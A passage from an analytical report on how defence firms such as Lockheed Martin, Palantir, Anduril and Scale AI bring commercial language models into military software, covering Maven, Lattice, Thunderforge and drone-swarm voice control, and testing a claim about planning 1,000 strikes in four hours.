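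Manufacturers also use the models for software and engineering. In a January 2026 talk reported by Aerospace America, Forrest said AI had taken weeks off the build schedule for Orion, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, by picking out tasks for engineers from design documents and manuals. It also generated tests to catch faults in new code. In the Joint Simulation Environment, a virtual battlefield where the US Air Force and Navy try out new fighter capabilities, operators can question an assistant instead of searching through manuals, and it can set up test scenarios. Lockheed also uses AI to turn three-dimensional designs into written instructions for factory workers, according to the Hartford Business Journal.

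Much less evidence supports the research and logistics uses in the Google agreements. Lockheed promised that Gemini would help it explore new materials and plan its supply chains, but has published no results from either.

Some of Lockheed's examples are older AI. In ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin VP Penelope Tarpley Is Working to Push Responsible AI Forward*, an interviewer asked Tarpley, who oversees space operations and analytics, about agentic AI and other automation. She cautioned against "sprinkling AI dust on a problem", and her main example was a useful but conventional prediction system that learned from historical data to warn when a mission-planning program might crash.

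Lockheed has mostly described intelligence analysis as a future use. The March 2025 agreement listed it among the uses, and the October announcement said that Gemini would find patterns in large datasets "in minutes rather than days". Post-mission analysis, one of Navigator's first listed uses, comes closest to an example. Droskoski counted more than 30 classified environments in Lockheed's AI programme, so the company could run language models on secret material. But that count covers AI of every kind, and Lockheed has not described a case in which a language model analysed intelligence for a customer.

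### Do the deals change weapons?

The clearest example of Lockheed using AI to change a weapon system is its update to Aegis, the combat system that directs the missiles on US Navy destroyers. Destroyers in the Red Sea were shooting down Houthi missiles and drones, and false alarms were overwhelming their radar operators. Lockheed's engineers trained machine-learning models on the ships' radar data and sent the models to the ships within 24 hours, according to the Hartford Business Journal. The update filtered out some of the false alarms. However, the models' task was to separate real objects from noise in radar signals, and neither published account mentions a language model.

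The other combat examples are similar. Forrest described retraining the image recognition on a small drone to help troops find objects hidden behind terrain. In May 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) hosted simulated four-against-four air battles between AI agents from different teams. Its partners were Ansys Government Initiatives, which makes simulation software, and a company called ATG, not the developers that supply its language models. In this field, "agent" has an older meaning: a program that learns by trial and error to fly and fight. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a language model flew the aircraft.

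Lockheed also brings in AI from startups. In October 2026 it chose the Ottawa company Contextere to help integrate an AI platform into Canada's CC-130J Hercules fleet, according to *Lockheed Martin taps Contextere to integrate AI platform into RCAF fleet* (Nichols, 2026). The Hercules is a transport aircraft, so this agreement is not evidence about weapons either.

A model like Gemini does not go inside a missile, partly because it needs too much hardware. The server that Google certifies has eight large processors and six power supplies of 2,800 watts each. It could fit on a ship or at a command post, but not in a missile's nose. Smaller open-weight models need much less hardware. Astris AI's platform can run on a server built for use outside a data centre, so a language model that helps a crew near the front is technically plausible, though Lockheed has not announced one.

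A stronger argument for the claim is that a language model can affect a weapon without being inside it. An engineer may use one to write part of a missile's software or to draft the tests for it. If reviewers miss a mistake the model makes, it goes into the finished weapon. A model that speeds up paperwork or factory instructions may also increase the number of weapons a company can build. The Hartford Business Journal reported that tools from the AI centre were supporting Lockheed's effort to quadruple production of critical munitions. Lockheed declined to comment on how it was using AI in that effort, and it has not said which weapons contain AI-written code.

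Language models probably have some influence on Lockheed's weapons, since 80,000 employees use Navigator and one of its main purposes is generating code. The public evidence supports an influence on how the company designs and makes weapons, but it does not show a language model from any of these partners choosing targets or guiding a missile. This distinction matters for the developers' rules because a ban on developing weapons could apply to an engineer who asks a model to debug missile software, while a ban on autonomous targeting would not.

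### Boeing, General Dynamics and RTX

Boeing's main documented alliance is with Palantir. Boeing (2025) announced on 23 September 2025 that its defence division would use Foundry, Palantir's data platform, across its factories and programmes. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Taps Palantir to Bring AI to Defense, Space Factories* (2025) reported that Boeing wanted to standardise how it analyses data at sites that make fighter jets, helicopters, missiles and satellites. Foundry can be used with or without a language model. Under the agreement, Palantir would also contribute AI expertise to undisclosed classified projects for Boeing's military customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether those projects involve weapons.

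Unlike Lockheed, which is bringing in Google's technology for its own employees, General Dynamics is delivering it to the armed forces. Its information-technology arm helped to deploy a rugged, portable version of Google's air-gapped cloud for the US Air Force. The system can handle data up to the Secret level, and Kobuke, an account manager at Google's public-sector division, presents it as a way for small, dispersed teams to process data when communications are poor.

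Another General Dynamics division, Mission Systems, and the missile and engine manufacturer RTX use a data platform from the cloud company Snowflake, according to a notice for Aviation Week's October 2026 webinar, *AI for Defense*. The notice mentions factories and supply chains but is too brief to show how much of this work involves generative AI.

David Pring-Mill, an analyst, told the Hartford Business Journal that Lockheed's approach to AI was the most comprehensive of any prime contractor's, "based on what's publicly visible". Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and BAE Systems have said less in public about language models than Lockheed has, which may reflect how they handle publicity as much as how they use the technology. Their most sensitive projects, like Boeing's with Palantir, would be classified anyway.

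## How do language models reach military users through Palantir?

Unlike Lockheed Martin, which brings in language models mainly for its own employees, Palantir provides them to soldiers and intelligence analysts through software that already holds the armed forces' data. Palantir gets the models from other companies, which its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, does not see as a weakness. In 2024 he argued that open and closed models were becoming more similar while the cost of running them fell, so the value lay "in the application and workflow layer", as The Stack's *Palantir boasts of military AI target detection wins as growth surges* reported.

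Palantir connects to outside models through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), the application layer between the user, the customer's data and the model. A customer who switches models keeps the same data, permissions and interface.

Pentagon staff can also use language models without Palantir. GenAI.mil, the department's main portal for AI tools, offers Google's Gemini and, more recently, tools from OpenAI and xAI, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who could not build agents on the portal or use it inside an email inbox. Palantir's software already connects to many other systems, and these connections are a large part of what the company sells.

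### The agreement with Anthropic and Amazon

In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to give US intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude. Each company supplied a different layer:

- Anthropic supplied the models, from its Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 families.
- Palantir supplied AIP and the environment in which the models ran. The Defense Information Systems Agency had accredited that environment at Impact Level 6, for data up to Secret.
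- Amazon supplied the underlying computing and SageMaker, its service for running and managing models.

Claude had become available in AIP on Amazon's cloud earlier that month. The companies said it would process large amounts of data, find patterns, help review and prepare documents, and inform officials' decisions in "time-sensitive situations". They promised officials would keep their authority to decide. The announcement did not mention weapons or targeting.

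Anthropic had little involvement with the model once it was installed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the procedure, which neither side disputed. Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which replaces the old one completely.

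The military has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. It includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore kept only one of the four powers that make up control, the power to set permitted uses. It held that power only by contract, under which the companies whose platforms carried Claude to the Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

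The arrangement expanded in April 2025, when Anthropic joined FedStart, a Palantir service that lets software companies run their products in an environment the government has already approved. Google agreed to host FedStart on its cloud, and *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart* (Palmer, 2025) named Anthropic as one of the companies that would benefit. A government office could therefore use Claude through Palantir on computers owned by Google, which sells a competing model.

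### Palantir's other model suppliers

Palantir's first announced route to a leading model on classified networks was through Microsoft. In August 2024, Microsoft said that Palantir would offer OpenAI's GPT-4 inside AIP on Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds (Microsoft, 2024). The agreement was between Palantir and Microsoft, which had its own right to sell OpenAI's models. The service still needed approval from government agencies.

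There is no sign that GPT-4 became important in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's main military product. Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions until the 2026 dispute, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and that connecting a model to a classified system took far more work than putting it on a public cloud. The announcement with Microsoft is therefore evidence that the companies planned a service, but not that soldiers used it.

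Palantir's alliance with NVIDIA gives customers more control over the model. In October 2025 NVIDIA announced that it would combine AIP with Nemotron, its family of open-weight models. The following June Palantir announced a system for running Nemotron in classified and air-gapped environments. The system records how staff use a model and trains the model further on those records. Government agencies can change the model's weights and own the resulting model. They could not do either with Claude. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, presented the system as an answer to customers who feared that their knowledge would end up in the weights of a closed model.

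The agreement with Google appears to be mainly commercial. In June 2026 Palantir announced a closer connection between AIP and Gemini. The announcement did not mention the armed forces, and its example was Eaton, an industrial manufacturer that uses the two together to turn engineering documents into price quotes. TBPN Digest's *Palantir integrates Grok into AIP, partnering with xAI for enterprise AI workflows* (2025), a news summary rather than a statement from either company, reported that Palantir had added xAI's Grok to AIP.

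Officials have since given better evidence about which models military users have. Michael said in September 2026 that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier. He said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no test results, and his department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. In October Sankar said the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nemotron, and that the people building an application choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was describing the whole department, so his remarks do not prove that Gemini or Nemotron runs in Maven.

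Some developers now also have their own classified agreements with the Pentagon. xAI reached one in February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). An officer may therefore use Grok through Palantir's interface under terms that xAI negotiated directly with the government. Constantin (2026) reported in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* that Sankar said in the autumn that Palantir still works with Anthropic and that he did not regret it.

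### How Maven organises its data

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, now use the Maven Smart System. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it has since reached about 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

The platform gathers drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. It also holds the positions and capabilities of friendly forces. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Toh and Mullins add that some of the data comes from commercial brokers and the open web.

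Palantir's software arranges these records in what the company calls an ontology. Each thing that matters to users, such as a vehicle, a unit or an airfield, is an object with properties and links to other objects. A truck's properties might include its type and last known position. An event, such as a radar contact, can also be an object, with a time and place. Suppose a satellite photographs a truck at a crossroads and, an hour later, a sensor picks up a radio message from the same spot. If the two records are in separate systems, an analyst has to notice the match. In the ontology, an analyst or a program can link both records to the truck, and everyone with permission then sees them together.

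The ontology also defines actions, which are the changes a given user or program may make. One action might mark a detection as confirmed, and another might assign a drone to watch the detected object. AIP can use the ontology to give a language model an object's properties as text, along with a list of the actions the model may propose, so the model doesn't need to interpret the format of every sensor.

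### What the language model does

Most of the work Maven is known for does not require a language model. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite or drone pictures and mark each with a yellow box. A person can then confirm or correct the label. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, was responsible for producing these models.

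More ordinary software helps match a target with a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and sees the aircraft or other weapons available nearby. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then chooses one, orders the attack and watches the result on a sensor feed. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks the options but does not list it among the tools that use language models.

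The language models work mainly with questions and documents. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe several tools:

- Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to the organisation's information and to other software.
- Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code.
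- A library of disclosure rules, which a language model helps to search, supports officials who decide what intelligence they may share with allies.

Language models can also use the output of image recognition. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told the project's historian, Katrina Manson, that a model can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. He said it could also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. In March 2026 Palantir described a case in which an outside company's system detected objects, Maven imported the detections, and an AIP agent answered questions about them. The agent relied on the other system's labels, so if that system had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher, the agent could have repeated the mistake in a fluent summary.

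### A request for courses of action

In an invented training exercise, a flood has closed a bridge, and a logistics officer needs three possible ways to get fuel to a battalion by morning. The table shows how this request could pass through Maven with the suppliers from the 2024 agreement.

| Step | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The officer types the question to an assistant in Maven | Palantir for the software; the armed forces for any assistant their staff have built |
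| Retrieval | AIP checks the officer's permissions and fetches the battalion's position, fuel stocks, available trucks and open roads | Palantir for the retrieval; the armed forces for the accuracy of their records |
| Computing | Servers on an approved network run the model | Amazon for the servers; Palantir for the accredited environment |
| Drafting | The model asks a route-planning program for driving times, then writes three options with the risks of each | Anthropic for the model; Palantir for its connection to the route planner |
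| Review | The officer checks the options against the map and records, corrects them and recommends one | The armed forces |
| Approval | The commander accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation | The armed forces |
| Order | Maven records the decision and sends the task to the transport unit | Palantir for the software; the armed forces for the order |

OpenAI or xAI would now take Anthropic's place. The rest of the arrangement could stay much the same, although a new model might need different standing instructions and its own approved servers.

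Palantir showed a similar sequence for combat in a 2023 demonstration. An analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received proposed courses of action, and used the same screen to advance parts of the plan. CSIS notes that the demonstration illustrated planned features rather than showing a system in use.

In the fuel example, the officer decides which option to recommend and the commander decides whether to approve it. Both decisions depend on what the earlier steps produced. The commander can reject any of the three routes, but may never learn of a fourth that the model left out. An officer who knows the area might notice the omission, especially with an hour to spare, but might miss it with only two minutes.

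Whoever sets up the workflow also decides which actions need approval. With a tool like Maven Logic, that could be a staff member who is not a programmer. A unit could reasonably let an agent update a fuel estimate by itself but require a signature before it sends trucks. The same software could let the agent do much more without approval, so a general promise of human oversight means little unless the unit specifies which actions need approval and who gives it.

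### Use in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Toh and Mullins report that the Maven platform has facilitated strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. They do not attribute any of its role in Iraq and Syria to a language model.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says that was ten times as many as was possible before Maven existed. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Sankar predicted that people would look back on the campaign as the first large combat operation really driven by AI.

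People still ran the process. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff* describes the stages at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. The command's intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets, along with lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites that forces must not strike. Specialists called weaponeers match munitions to targets, such as bunker-busting bombs to buried facilities. Strategy staff combine the results into a war plan, and the operations team turns the plan into air tasking orders, which assign missions to aircraft, typically two days ahead. Maven has sped up every stage, according to the account.

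CSIS cites press reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in Iran, and through an unspecified Palantir system in the January 2026 capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's former president. Neither the companies nor the Pentagon has explained in detail what Claude did. The best clue is in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* (Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues, 2026), which reported that Palantir's customers used Anthropic's models to identify patterns across large volumes of classified data.

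In *Kill Chain*, Baker (2026) criticised the press for asking whether Claude had selected targets, including a school in Minab, when the targeting ran on Maven. He is right that Maven could find and rank targets without a chatbot. But Claude was one of the tools inside Maven, so it may still have contributed. For example, it could have summarised the reports that led an analyst to propose a target.

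### Can one person plan 1,000 strikes in four hours?

Sankar made his most specific claim about Maven's speed on the CBS programme *Face the Nation* on 11 October 2026. He said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. He added that AI was not picking the targets.

At 40 hours a week, 50 people work 4,000 hours in two weeks. One person doing the same work in four hours would reduce labour by the claimed factor of 1,000. If the original planners worked wartime shifts of 12 hours a day for 14 days, they would have worked 8,400 hours, and the factor would be 2,100.

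Four hours divided among 1,000 strikes is 14.4 seconds each. Nobody can examine the intelligence on a building, check for civilians nearby and choose a suitable bomb in that time. The figure therefore makes most sense for a narrower task, such as assigning aircraft and times to targets that people have already identified and approved. If the four hours did include those checks, software would have to do nearly all of them, which would be hard to reconcile with Sankar's description of AI's role.

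An estimate from Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven in its early years, offers another test of the claim. He said in March 2026 that, before this technology, people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and three per cent analysing it. If software eliminated all the gathering, 4,000 hours of work would fall to 120, which is 30 times Sankar's figure. To reach four hours, the software would also have to do almost all the analysis. Cukor was speaking loosely, but his numbers suggest that better access to data would cut the time by a factor of about 33, not 1,000.

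Other estimates are also lower, though they measure different things. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told Manson that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is a fiftyfold increase in speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. That is a hundredfold reduction in staff, but it compares exercises with a war. Claude can have contributed little to it, because it became available in AIP only in November 2024.

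If one targeting cell in the Iraq comparison had more than 2,000 staff, Sankar's starting figure of 50 planners probably covered only part of the workforce behind a campaign of 1,000 strikes a day. In Stan's account, Sankar did not identify the earlier operation or define "planning". Both the earlier and later totals would be much higher if they included the analysts who build the target database, the weaponeers, the lawyers, the crews who plan their own flights and the engineers who maintain the software.

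Sankar is also a senior executive at the company selling the system. In March he had made the more modest claim that planners worked in "a fraction of the time" and that US forces carried out more than twice as many strikes a day as in earlier conflicts of that scale, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. Palantir's 2024 announcement with Anthropic included a similar before-and-after figure for an insurance company that cut part of its work from two weeks to three hours. Such comparisons can be accurate for the task the company chose, but they are weaker evidence of how much time an organisation saves overall.

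A large saving in staff work is still plausible. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and that combining them would eliminate much of that work. But the war also exposed a gap in planning. A headquarters that can plan 1,000 strikes in an afternoon may run short of weapons sooner, and Stanley told a conference in September that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions stocks.

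Faster planning is not necessarily more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early military AI in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm to civilians. Today's Maven is far more capable than that early software, so its record may be better. Testing that would require counting mistaken strikes before and after it was introduced. Sankar's comparison covers only the planners' time.

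## What have Anduril and other defence startups built with technology firms?

Palantir mostly leaves hardware to others, while Anduril sells its own drones, sensors and missiles along with Lattice, the software that connects them. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have all joined projects that involve Lattice. The announcements attracted a lot of attention, but there is little public evidence of generative AI working in any of these projects. Anduril's agreements with other defence companies have had a clearer result, because the Army has chosen Lattice as part of the foundation that other companies' AI will run on.

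### How Lattice works

Anduril's Lattice software takes in reports from radars, cameras, drones and other sensors, matches those that concern the same object, and shows the result on one map. Operators can also use it to assign tasks to drones and other devices. The devices share data over what Anduril calls a mesh network, in which each device can pass information to its neighbours. Army Technology describes the mesh as a way to keep command and control working where communications are limited or damaged. In March 2026, soldiers in Colorado used Lattice to feed continuous aerial surveillance into the Army's new command system, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026).

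Drone defence is one of Lattice's main uses. Janes reports that Lattice will combine sensor data and automate parts of fire control (aiming and firing a weapon) in IBCS Maneuver, an Army air-defence programme. The table shows the usual stages of drone defence and where a language model could help.

| Stage | What happens | Usual software | Possible use of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar or camera picks up something in the air | Signal processing and image recognition | None |
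| Combine | Software matches the reports and follows one object | Statistical tracking | None |
| Identify | The operator learns whether it is a bird, a friendly aircraft or a threat | Image recognition and fixed rules | Comparing the track with written flight plans and intelligence reports |
| Choose | The operator picks a jammer, an interceptor or no response | Rules and ranking programs | Explaining the options in plain words |
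| Engage | Software aims the chosen weapon | Fire-control calculations | None |
| Report | The unit records what happened | Databases | Drafting the report |

The short time available to respond to a drone limits the model's role. A crew that detects a drone two kilometres away, approaching at 180 kilometres an hour, has 40 seconds before it arrives. A language model that takes five seconds to answer uses an eighth of that time. The model would be more useful before an attack, when it could summarise a night's sightings, or when many drones arrive together and the operator cannot read every alert.

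### OpenAI and defence against drones

OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on 4 December 2024, eleven months after OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses. In a joint statement, carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), they promised to improve the ability of American counter-drone systems to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". An Anduril spokesperson said that OpenAI's models would help turn battlefield data into something operators could use, according to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024). The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Defense One suggested that the deal might be connected to a new $100 million Pentagon contract for Anduril to gather and organise such data.

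The companies said they would limit the partnership's focus to protecting American and allied personnel from attack by drones and other aerial devices. OpenAI's usage policy still banned using its service to "develop or use weapons". The partnership is hard to reconcile with that ban, because responding to a drone can mean firing an interceptor missile, which is a weapon. The joint statement also listed "legacy manned platforms", meaning older aircraft with crews, among the threats that American forces face. Although the promised work was on drones, a system that helped to shoot down a crewed aircraft would help to kill people.

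A limit to defensive purposes is also hard to maintain because defensive and offensive systems share components. Software that tracks a drone can often be adapted to track a truck, and a program that assigns interceptors to targets can assign attack drones in much the same way. Lattice already serves both purposes. At an Army exercise in the Mojave desert in the summer of 2026, it connected several TITAN vehicles, mobile stations that recommend targets for long-range weapons (Lawrence, 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). There is no sign that an OpenAI model was used, but the exercise shows that putting a model into Lattice is not enough to confine the model to defence.

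The companies could still enforce the limit technically by installing the model only in the counter-drone application, letting it read only data about objects in the air, and allowing it to write summaries but not assign weapons. OpenAI would also need someone it trusted to read the logs. Neither company has published terms of this kind.

Anduril's counter-drone business has grown since then. It won an Army competition for counter-drone fire control in October 2025 (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*), and the IBCS Maneuver deal followed in November. Systems for fire control and combining sensor data worked without language models long before 2024, so these contracts are not evidence that the partnership produced anything. Two years after the announcement, neither OpenAI nor Anduril has publicly shown a working product from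 it.

### Voice control of drone groups

Later in December 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX and OpenAI might bid together for defence contracts. By February 2026, OpenAI and SpaceX were competing against each other in a $100 million Pentagon contest. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, organised the contest. According to NextGenDefense, the unit wanted software called Orchestrator that would let a person direct a group of air, ground and sea drones by voice or text.

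OpenAI took part in the US drone swarm trial through two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected to compete. The Decoder identifies one as Applied Intuition, best known for self-driving vehicle software. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026)). This limit is more precise than the one in the Anduril partnership because it restricts the model to one function, which an engineer can check by looking at what the model receives and can send.

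If an operator says, "Send four drones to search the riverbank east of the bridge," speech recognition turns the words into text. A language model then fills in a form with the number of drones, the task and the area. Ordinary software checks that four drones are available and that the area is within the permitted boundary. A planning program divides up the riverbank, and the autopilots fly the drones.

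The model never steers a drone in this design, but its mistakes can still matter. If it writes "west" instead of "east", the order may pass every check, because both banks are legitimate places to search. The risk is greater with armed drones. An operator might say "the second truck" while looking at a road with five trucks on it. If the model picks which truck that means, it has effectively chosen the target, even though its job is only to translate. The software could show its interpretation on a map and wait for the operator to confirm it, which would catch many of these errors but add a few seconds.

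The Decoder reports that several defence officials worried about putting generative AI into weapons platforms and wanted it used only to translate commands. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January 2026, was more ambitious and called for AI agents across the battlefield.

Four of the five main American model developers sought a part in the drone swarm contest. SpaceX and xAI entered. Google submitted a successful proposal, but told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. It did so after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its restrictions. Anthropic presumably saw a way to control a swarm by voice without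 creating the fully autonomous weapons it opposed. Public reports do not show any of these models directing a swarm in military service.

### Meta and the soldier's headset

Meta and Anduril have produced equipment that soldiers have tried on. They announced in May 2025 that they would build mixed-reality devices, which overlay digital information on the wearer's view, and connect them to Lattice (ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR* (2025)). Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, previously founded Oculus, the virtual-reality company that Meta bought in 2014.

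The companies were entering a field where Microsoft had failed. Its headset for the Army, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, was once expected to be worth up to $22 billion, but soldiers complained that it was heavy and made them nauseous. In February 2025 Microsoft asked to hand the contract to Anduril. The Army agreed in April, but it also gave up on fielding any version of it and started a new programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Anduril had to compete for the replacement. That September it won $159 million to develop prototypes, and a startup called Rivet won $195 million (DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025)). Elbit Systems of America is also working on the programme.

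DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reports that Anduril developed glasses for the program with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley, and that Army Rangers had just tested them in the field. The first version of the system also includes a bar of night-vision sensors, a small computer, a battery and a controller. Anduril had made at most a few hundred of these systems by August 2026. Quay Barnett, who runs this part of Anduril, said the sensor bar, which folds down over the glasses at night, was a good starting point but not the right solution for night use. The second version will put a digital display closer to the eye. Anduril is due to deliver 170 prototypes, and tests are due to begin in early 2027. Barnett said the Army could choose a winner and order production in fiscal 2028.

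Generative AI is a peripheral part of this project. Luckey promoted EagleEye, Anduril's family of helmets and glasses, as "a new teammate" and an AI partner in the soldier's display. Barnett was more modest, saying that Anduril was spending its own money on voice activation. He said soldiers could gain a lot from wearing "frontier models", the most capable available, but that this went beyond the Army's original request. He did not name a model. Llama is an obvious candidate, since Anduril has had Meta's permission to use it for military work since November 2024. Meta's demonstrated contribution, however, is its experience with glasses.

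### Thunderforge and military planning

Thunderforge was built around language models from the start. The Defense Innovation Unit awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI on 5 March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Scale AI contributes agentic applications, Anduril contributes Lattice and Microsoft contributes language-model technology. The first users were to be the American military headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe.

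The aim was to help planners work through large amounts of operational data, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Defense One (2025) lists three tasks: developing campaigns, dividing resources across a whole region, and strategic assessment. These tasks suit a language model better than shooting down drones does, because staff work on them for days or weeks and much of the material is text.

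The Defense Innovation Unit said the system would combine language models with simulations and wargames. For example, planners might ask how many refuelling aircraft to move from one base to another. Lattice could supply the aircraft's current positions, and an agent could draft several options. A simulation could then run each option many times with different weather and losses, and the model could summarise how the options compare. The estimates would come from the simulation and depend on its assumptions, such as how often aircraft break down. A well-written summary could make a weak assumption harder to notice. Scale AI promised that its agents would always work "under human oversight", but a planner who sees only the summary would oversee very little of the process.

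It is also unclear whose model Thunderforge uses. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as well as its own. If Thunderforge uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI's conditions might have to pass through both Microsoft and Scale AI before they reach the military.

Scale AI called Thunderforge the Pentagon's "first foray" into using AI agents in and across military workflows. Neither the company nor the Pentagon has disclosed the contract's value or published results showing how well the prototype worked. In May 2026 Scale AI won a $500 million Pentagon contract to help sift data and assist decisions, five times the size of its September 2025 deal, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The new contract's purpose overlaps with Thunderforge's, but that doesn't prove that the two headquarters use Thunderforge or that the new money pays for it.

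### The companies that connect the data

Language models used in a headquarters depend on its data, so the companies that connect that data have some influence over which models soldiers can use, even if they have no say in how developers train them.

Palantir and Anduril formed a consortium in December 2024, the same month as Anduril's partnership with OpenAI. The law firm Fenwick summarised the consortium's aim as solving problems of "data readiness and processing at scale". Data is ready for AI once it is stored, labelled and in a form that a program can read. A drone may record hours of video that nobody keeps, or that stays on a computer in the field where developers can't use it for training. Anduril's software runs close to the sensors and Palantir's mostly in large data centres, so the companies had a practical reason to combine them.

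There is little public record of the consortium's work, but the same combination of products is now part of Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's programme to replace its separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with a shared set of data. The Army tested the programme with two divisions. A team led by Anduril received $99.6 million over 11 months to build a complete prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado (U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*). A second agreement, worth $26 million over up to 16 months, covered an integrated data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii (U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*). Lockheed Martin led the team there.

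On 22 June 2026 the Army announced that Anduril would lead the "common data layer baseline" for both divisions. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Lattice and Palantir's Foundry together move data between units in the field and the cloud. A smaller company, Raft, provides registries (directories of the available data and services) and tools that convert data between formats. Anduril and Lockheed each continue to assemble the full system for their own division, including the applications and algorithms.

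The Army based the decision on ten months of exercises, but it has not published a comparison of the two systems. The exercises did not test them on equal terms, because Anduril's prototype agreement was almost four times as large as Lockheed's and covered more. Officials and both companies have called the two efforts complementary, but Lockheed must now help to install a data layer led by Anduril (DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026)). Anduril hoped to finish that work in Hawaii by the end of the year. In July, after a large exercise in California, the Army said the system was ready to spread across the force (U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026)).

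The Army did not name a language model in its June statement. DefenseScoop reports that data, applications and AI models will pass through Lattice. To get its model into the system, a developer will need a connection to the data layer and a place in an application, and the companies leading each division help decide which applications that division gets. As with Palantir's AIP, a common layer could make models easier to swap, but the layer would be harder to replace because every application would depend on it.

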